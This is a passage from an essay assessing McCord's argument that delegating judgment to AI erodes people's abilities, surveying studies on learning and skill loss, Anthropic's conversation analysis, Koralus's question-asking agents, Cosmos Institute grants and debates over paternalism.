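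Other studies found that AI helped people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 participants, people given mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, against less than 2% for those given no help. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between shorter and longer use, though longer use should have worse results if harm builds up over time. This is weak evidence against McCord, because a course lasts months at most and he is talking about decades.

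Most of these experiments also show people failing to learn something new. There is less evidence of people losing skills they already had, as Elena did. Liu and colleagues cite research by Budzyń and colleagues on endoscopists, which raised the possibility that doctors lose skill after working with AI, but the research was observational and can't establish the cause. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that a firm answer is hard to get because experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' usage data cover far more people but don't record what they can do without AI. The paper acknowledges that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

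### Handing over the question of what to want

McCord worries mainly about questions that, unlike fraction problems, have no right answers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) come closer to this concern. They used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or decisions that depended on their values.

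Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Some users asked for word-for-word romantic messages, apparently sent them unchanged, and kept coming back for the next one, as Bi's friend does with ChatGPT. A few later regretted it and told Claude that "it wasn't me".

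Users gave the risky conversations more approval than average, which fits McCord's view that people will welcome what weakens them. But approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, so people do object when they notice. Risky conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving feedback.

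The study shows that some people hand over the kind of decision McCord cares about, but it can't show whether they get worse at making such decisions, because Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately instead of following people over time. They also define disempowerment by what happens to people's beliefs, judgments and actions, not their abilities, so losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if a person needs it to see the world accurately or live by their values. They found no confirmed case of a user adopting a moral judgment that conflicted with their own values, although a user who had done so might never realise it.

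So the experiments measure a decline in a skill other than judgment, and the conversation data concern judgment but don't show whether it declines. The best link between them is persistence. Working out whether to leave a marriage means staying with an unpleasant question for a long time, and someone used to instant answers might give up sooner. That is plausible, but three skipped arithmetic problems are weak evidence for it. A better test would follow people for a year or two while some of them let an AI system make their everyday choices. Researchers could then ask both groups to choose between two job offers without help, and see whether the people who had deferred found it harder to explain what mattered to them, or had moved towards the priorities reflected in the system's choices.

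Delegation might give people more practice with ends. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) draws on interviews with 13 junior software developers. Twelve no longer asked senior colleagues about syntax or implementation, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about business rules and the overall design, which is closer to asking what the software is for. Most of the 13 also thought they learned less deeply with AI, so it isn't clear that they were better prepared for the larger questions.

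McCord sometimes supports his case with an estimate of how much of life AI already touches. In *How can we develop AI that helps, rather than harms, people?*, he writes that AI "already mediates 20 per cent of our waking hours", counting smartphones, automated systems and digital interfaces. He cites no study for the number, and the Cosmos Institute's estimate for recommender systems alone, a much narrower category, was about the same. The figure is roughly right for time spent on phones. Surveys reported in Gonville & Caius College's *Seeking control in an age of aimless scrolling* (2026) put the average for British adults at four hours a day, or a quarter of a sixteen-hour waking day. But a woman who spends an hour texting her sister hasn't delegated anything, so the figure is weak evidence of how much judgment people have given up.

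### Who would lose most

McCord predicts that delegating to AI will weaken some people's judgment more than others'. He expects people with strong habits of deliberation to use AI as a source of information and still make the decision themselves, while others let AI decide. He expects this split to follow existing inequalities in parenting and education, and he calls it the deepest inequality.

Some long-term evidence supports McCord's view. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. There was no such link among users who had made the rosters for elite student competitions. These groups resemble McCord's two populations, but the competitions ban AI, so the rosters may simply consist of the people who had learned the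 most while using it.

Other results suggest that ability and experience offer less protection than McCord expects. In the second fraction experiment, the people who went on to ask for answers had done about as well as everyone else in the opening test. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study scored lower with AI at every level of experience. Two of the junior developers, one with a year in the job and the other with four months, had strict rules about understanding any code they used. These findings could reflect a difference in habits, but they don't show that the habits come from schooling or upbringing. McCord's third study also fits poorly with his view, since the people who knew most about AI were the worst judges of their performance with it.

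In the conversation data, Sharma and colleagues found that the risk rose with a user's distress and dependence, and about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. So a well-read lawyer in the middle of a divorce may hand over more of her judgment than a contented teenager who left school early. AI isn't necessarily harmful to disadvantaged people, either. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes AI mentoring for socioeconomically disadvantaged students that prohibited ready-made answers and made students reflect on their strategies. The mentoring appears to have helped them manage their own learning.

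Age may matter more than class. In the Cosmos Institute essay on greatness, McCord argues that the people who use AI best today still rely on reading and judgment they acquired before it arrived, and that nobody knows what will be left once that inheritance runs out. The argument is reasonable, but it makes his prediction hard to test on adults, because he can attribute any good result to their earlier training. A better test would use people who are still learning to think, and the closest example so far is Bastani's study of students in grades nine to eleven. Those whose AI tutor withheld the answers did no worse than classmates who had no AI.

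## What would AI that strengthens judgment look like?

In the Cosmos Institute's essay on greatness, McCord responds to the objection that teachers, parents and traditions shape how people think, yet are not considered despotic. His answer can also serve as a test for AI tools. A good teacher sets a student questions to prepare her to set her own. A tutelary power may look after her just as well, but it is content for her to need it forever. Even a wise and gentle philosopher-king fails this test, because he looks after his subjects without trying to make them more capable.

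Researchers can apply the test by taking the tool away and seeing what people can do without it. The test is demanding because McCord wants tools that leave users more capable than before. The AI tutor in Bastani's experiment did no harm, but students learned no more with it than they did from ordinary practice.

### Why McCord turns to builders

McCord's remedy is to "return resistance at the point where it can strengthen the user". For Elena, the journalist, that might mean an assistant that asks what she thinks the story is before it summarises the documents. He gives this job to the philosopher-builder, a technologist who asks what a technology is for as well as how to build it. He told Green that most technologists take their sense of a technology's purpose from the market or from their small circle in Silicon Valley.

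McCord looks to builders before regulators because of a contrast he draws between Montesquieu and Tocqueville. Montesquieu defended bodies that already stood between the king and his subjects, such as the regional courts. The French Revolution had abolished those bodies by the time Tocqueville wrote, so he looked for places where people still practised freedom, and found them in American townships, juries and associations. McCord concludes that habits matter more than statutes, and that people who have kept the habit of governing themselves don't need the statute. A tool that someone uses every day at work forms habits, so he thinks its design is the best place to intervene.

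### An agent that asks questions

Koralus (2025), the director of the Oxford lab, gives the most developed plan for such a tool in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*. He starts from a dilemma created by the growing number of choices in modern life. A person who refuses AI help with them may become ineffective, especially if her competitors accept it, but if she accepts it, her priorities may gradually come from the system. Koralus discloses in the published version that Cosmos grants to Oxford supported the work, so the paper isn't independent support for McCord.

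Koralus argues that nudging becomes more dangerous when AI does it. Everyone sees the same warning label on a soft drink and can complain about it, but if an AI system warns one person and not her neighbour, they have no shared experience to argue about. A general notice that the system "may contain nudges" would be as useless as a cookie banner. An AI adviser also relies on fixed assumptions about how the world works, so its users rarely try the options it ranks low and don't find out when those assumptions are wrong. Workers whose employers enrol them in index funds, for instance, get little practice at financial planning. They could be badly placed if privately owned AI companies came to dominate the economy and the funds missed the growth.

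His argument against Sunstein fits poorly with this. Sunstein holds that nudges are inevitable because every choice comes in some frame. Koralus replies that framing effects are hard to find, and cites a meta-analysis that found no evidence for nudging after correcting for publication bias. If ordinary nudges are that weak, personalised ones would have to be far stronger to threaten anyone's autonomy. He also cites an experiment in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which suggests they may be. But a long conversation is much more than a nudge, so the experiment is better evidence that AI can persuade people than that it can nudge them.

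Koralus wants agents to raise questions instead. Suppose a man believes that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone asks him about a woman who looks at a broken watch that happens to show the right time. Like most people, he decides that she doesn't know the time, and he gives up the definition. Koralus argues that the new view is the man's own, whoever asked the question, because he used his own judgment to reach it.

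The aim is what Koralus calls erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"). A person's judgment is in equilibrium, relative to a set of questions, if she would still hold it after considering any of them. She needn't consider them all. For example, if she has stocked her fridge with care, she can eat whatever is in it, because she would stand by her choice after considering questions about health and cost. She would have no such assurance if she had filled the fridge with cake and champagne.

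Questions can also push people out of equilibrium. Suppose a hurried customer is about to order fish and vegetables, a choice he would endorse on reflection. The delivery app asks whether he has seen what's popular today, and he orders a popular dish instead for fear of missing out. An agent therefore has to choose questions that help the user reach a judgment he would keep, and Koralus thinks an agent can do this only if it seeks the truth itself.

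The questions come from what McCord calls an inquiry complex, which he described to Green as the space of further questions that any one question opens. The paper defines it more narrowly, as a structured set of questions that a community of truth-seekers has learned, so far, to expect a judgment to withstand. Philosophers who disagree about the answers still largely agree on which questions a good essay must address. An agent would hold such sets for many subjects and behave like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has addressed the main questions but doesn't try to convert her.

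A simple version of AI that strengthens judgment needs no new technology. In *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026), researchers used written instructions to make a language model press students for evidence and raise the views of people they had overlooked, without making the decision for the students.

### A job offer, handled two ways

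A hospital pharmacist earns $95,000 and lives ten minutes from work. A drug company offers her $120,000 for a job fifty minutes away. A recommending agent infers from her past behaviour how much she cares about pay, free time and interesting work, then scores both jobs out of ten.

| | Inferred weight | Hospital | Drug company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 50% | 6 | 9 |
| Free time | 30% | 8 | 5 |
| Interest | 20% | 7 | 7 |
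| Weighted score | | 6.8 | 7.4 |

It recommends that she accept. If free time counted for 50% and pay for 30%, the hospital would score higher, 7.2 to 6.6, so the recommendation depends on weights she never set.

A questioning agent starts by asking what she is inclined to do, and she too says she will accept. It calculates that the longer commute would take another 80 minutes a day, or about 290 hours over 220 working days, and asks where she would find the time. She says she would lose some evenings and can live with that. Then it asks whether she would still want to leave if her manager left first, and she realises that she wouldn't. Her judgment was not in equilibrium, because one reasonable question overturned it. She asks the hospital about moving to another department, an option that wasn't in the table.

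She might equally have kept her first answer and understood it better. Either way, the conversation took an evening. A recommending agent that showed how it weighted each factor and let her change the weights would have given her some of the same help in five minutes, though it probably wouldn't have brought up the manager.

### What Cosmos has funded

McCord told Green about a fellow at the Oxford lab who had led a research team at OpenAI and came to study how machines could help people cultivate virtue, a question with no obvious business case. For smaller ideas, Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants* offers up to $10,000 and 90 days to build a working prototype. McCord said in October 2025 that the institute had backed 100 projects in a year. It also supports people who start organisations. Its first incubation fellow launched an Institute for Decentralized AI with five funded places at Oxford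 and Stanford, according to the institute's *New Decentralized AI Project and Philosophy x Entrepreneurship Series* (2025).

In June 2026 the Cosmos Institute added a research group to study autonomy, truth-seeking and decentralisation. The institute's *Introducing the Cosmos Research Group* names eight new senior fellows. Five of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, so McCord has access to some of the builders he wants to persuade.

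Cosmos Institute's *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees* describes each project in its largest round in one line. PAUSE is a chatbot that resists giving final verdicts on difficult questions. Hold Me To It lets students write their own guardrails to keep their use of AI in line with their goals. Preference-First Medical AI asks patients what they value before it recommends a treatment.

Cosmos Institute's *Radical ethical disagreement, latent reasoning, replication crises, and more* describes another tool, Consider, which Oxford's Design Bioethics Laboratory built for subjects so divisive that people avoid discussing them. The user states an opinion, chooses how disagreeable the AI should be, and argues with it for ten minutes. Consider then gives feedback on the user's moral beliefs and on where the two sides agreed. The team held a seminar with 16 experts, and even they instinctively tried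 to beat the AI instead of using it to reflect.

Neither announcement reports a measured effect on users' judgment for any of these four tools. Some of the new grants fund measurement, including a field study of when personal AI returns people to their own questions and a benchmark for whether AI improves or degrades the way people form beliefs. Somewhat encouragingly, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports research, presented by Renee Gosline, in which well-placed friction improved outcomes with little loss of efficiency. But McCord's test concerns people's abilities once the tool is gone, and better outcomes with the tool don't settle that.

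### Education before usefulness

McCord doesn't expect tools alone to strengthen independent judgment. In Cosmos Institute's *Will AI Enhance Human Freedom and Happiness?*, a debate with the MIT chemical engineer Bernhardt Trout, he also called for liberal education to do so. McCord was the optimist in that debate, while Trout warned about what AI does to people when it works as intended, a concern that later became McCord's own theme.

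Cosmos Institute's April 2026 essay *You Are Not a Function* draws on Wilhelm von Humboldt to develop the case for education. After Napoleon crushed Prussia in 1806, most people thought the country needed officers and engineers. Humboldt, who had to redesign its schools and universities, put *Bildung* first, meaning the development of all a person's powers through contact with things that resist her. The essay applies this idea to students who choose whichever job looks safest from machines. Many rushed into computer science, and AI then began to disrupt the work they had trained for. If AI shortens routine instruction, schools could spend the time saved on hard problems and serious books, provided that students still have to struggle with them.

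The essay admits that "Become a whole person" sounds like advice from someone who has never worried about rent. It also holds that nobody can specify a well-formed person in advance without turning formation into training, which makes it hard to tell whether an AI tutor is succeeding. Chris Pang, a winner of the Cosmos Institute's essay contest on Tocqueville and technology, offers a partial solution. He points out that dependency and indoctrination have observable effects, so a school could at least check that a tutor isn't causing them.

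### The question to Anthropic

In May 2026 the Cosmos Institute's McCord spoke with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and a founding fellow of Cosmos, who had just given a lecture at Oxford. In their conversation, which the institute published, McCord applied his test by asking whether Claude makes people better thinkers when it is "not in the room". Clark replied that Claude had interviewed 80,000 users about their hopes and fears for AI. He thought grappling with the subject had probably done them good, but added, "We haven't measured the effect of that".

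Clark said more about design. He had once told Claude that he felt low and couldn't decide between going to an art show with friends and staying in to work and talk to Claude. It told him to go to the show. He thinks this advice, and some about his father, worked because he had already thought the problems through on his own. He worries about people who have no diary or other place to form a view before they consult an AI system. He suggested prompts, like those from Nintendo and Netflix, that would tell users to take a break or to talk to the people they keep asking about. But he called deciding when Claude should step in "a deeply frightening policy question" because it sets paternalism against individual sovereignty. His approach was to share more data and let outsiders help run experiments.

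Anthropic has since done some of this. In July it launched Reflect, a dashboard that shows people how they use Claude. Android Authority's *Anthropic's new Claude Reflect is basically Spotify Wrapped crossed with Digital Wellbeing* (2026) reports that users can set quiet hours and get reminders to stop, and that the dashboard can also suggest new uses for Claude. Anthropic also analysed about 250,000 Claude conversations each for researchers at Stanford and Oxford. But conversations can't show how people think without Claude, and reminders target time spent, which is the wrong measure. Someone can spend two hours testing an argument against Claude and think more sharply afterwards, or take two minutes to hand over a decision by asking it which job to take.

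### Would anyone choose the harder tool?

A reader of McCord's essay on greatness asked whether the big AI companies would ever offer a switch for "cognitive friction", since products grow by being convenient. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gives some support to this doubt. In one of its studies, people without AI suspended judgment 36% of the time, while those who could ask an AI tool for advice almost never suspended judgment, though they were still free to. PAUSE can withhold its verdict, but its users can get one from another chatbot in seconds.

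Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, would regard McCord's whole programme as futile. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy. They argue that inventions arrive when their prerequisites do, as when Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day, so builders have little control over what gets invented. They also argue that tools that assist people will lose to machines that replace them, because a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. This argument applies even more strongly to a questioning agent than to a vacuum cleaner, because the agent's purpose is to keep the person involved.

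Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people can steer technology. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never built carts, so having the ingredients for an invention doesn't guarantee its use. Solar power couldn't compete with coal until subsidies, investment and talent made it cheap. Drago expects workers who fear replacement to form a huge market for tools that keep them competitive, and he thinks this demand will make the tools improve quickly. He admits he can't guarantee success. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since the Mechanize essay ends by advertising jobs and Drago's company, Workshop Labs, builds personal AI.

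Drago is right that the future isn't fixed, but solar power is a poor model for a questioning agent because it supplies the same electricity as coal without requiring extra effort from the customer. It also needed public subsidies, which makes it an awkward example for anyone who would rather rely on builders than on government. Gyms and language courses are a closer comparison. People pay to make an effort when they want the ability it brings, though many soon stop going. Questioning tools will probably sell best to people who already like to think things through, the group McCord worries about least.

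The argument from competition is also weaker outside work. An employer who buys output will prefer the faster system, but the pharmacist is under no competitive pressure to decide quickly what to do with her life. The main obstacle to her using an AI that strengthens her judgment is that she is tired and the other chatbot is easier to use.

### Who picks the questions?

Koralus concedes that a tutor's own opinions guide which questions a student explores. If the agent had asked the pharmacist about her pension instead of her manager, she might have taken the job. She is unlikely to notice a question the agent didn't ask, whereas she can see a recommendation and reject it.

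As safeguards, McCord wants users to own their agents, choose the communities whose questions the agents draw on, and be able to switch to competitors. He also wants privacy strict enough to protect freedom of thought, since people will tell these agents about things they haven't yet made up their minds on. A user could still pick a community that never asks anything uncomfortable. Laws are also needed to stop a company from altering a user's agent without permission, or a government from demanding its records, so the remedy depends on the questions about power that McCord assigns to Montesquieu.

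Builders who decide where users need resistance are paternalists too. If a chatbot questions people by default and lets them turn the questions off, it is nudging them, just as Sunstein's engines do. The best answer to this objection is to let people choose the resistance themselves, as Hold Me To It does. Michael Schrage of MIT proposes something similar for agents. As the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes it, an "Agent Charter" would set out in advance what an agent may decide alone and what it must bring back for review. An executive could write it when she is rested, knowing that at midnight, with seventeen decisions waiting, she will just want to be done with them.

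This removes most of the paternalism, but it helps only people who take the trouble to write a charter. Bi's friend, who is happy to let ChatGPT pick his restaurants, won't. A builder who wants to reach him has to choose a default for him. A visible default that he can switch off with one click seems a small imposition, and McCord could accept it. McCord's disagreement with Sunstein would then be about the purpose of nudges rather than nudging itself.

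### Protecting institutions as well as tools

The other winner of the Cosmos Institute's contest, who writes as A. E. Snow, thinks the danger goes beyond the design of tools. Tocqueville's tutelary state still needed people to work, vote and fight, so it had a reason to keep them capable. If AI can do much of this, the state and the market no longer have that reason. A chess club still does, because it can't exist without players. Snow wants the state to protect many such associations, prevent any one of them from absorbing the rest, and let them keep some of their activities private from officials who can use AI to monitor everything.

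Snow's proposal is closer to Tocqueville than a questioning chatbot is, because the Americans Tocqueville described learned to govern themselves by dealing with one another. It also gives law a larger role than McCord does. McCord is probably right that no statute can restore a habit that a whole people has lost, but people who still have the habit may still need statutes. Tocqueville considered the jury one of the best schools of self-government, and jurors attend because a court summons them. The law makes them meet and persuade one another, which the pharmacist never has to do with her agent.
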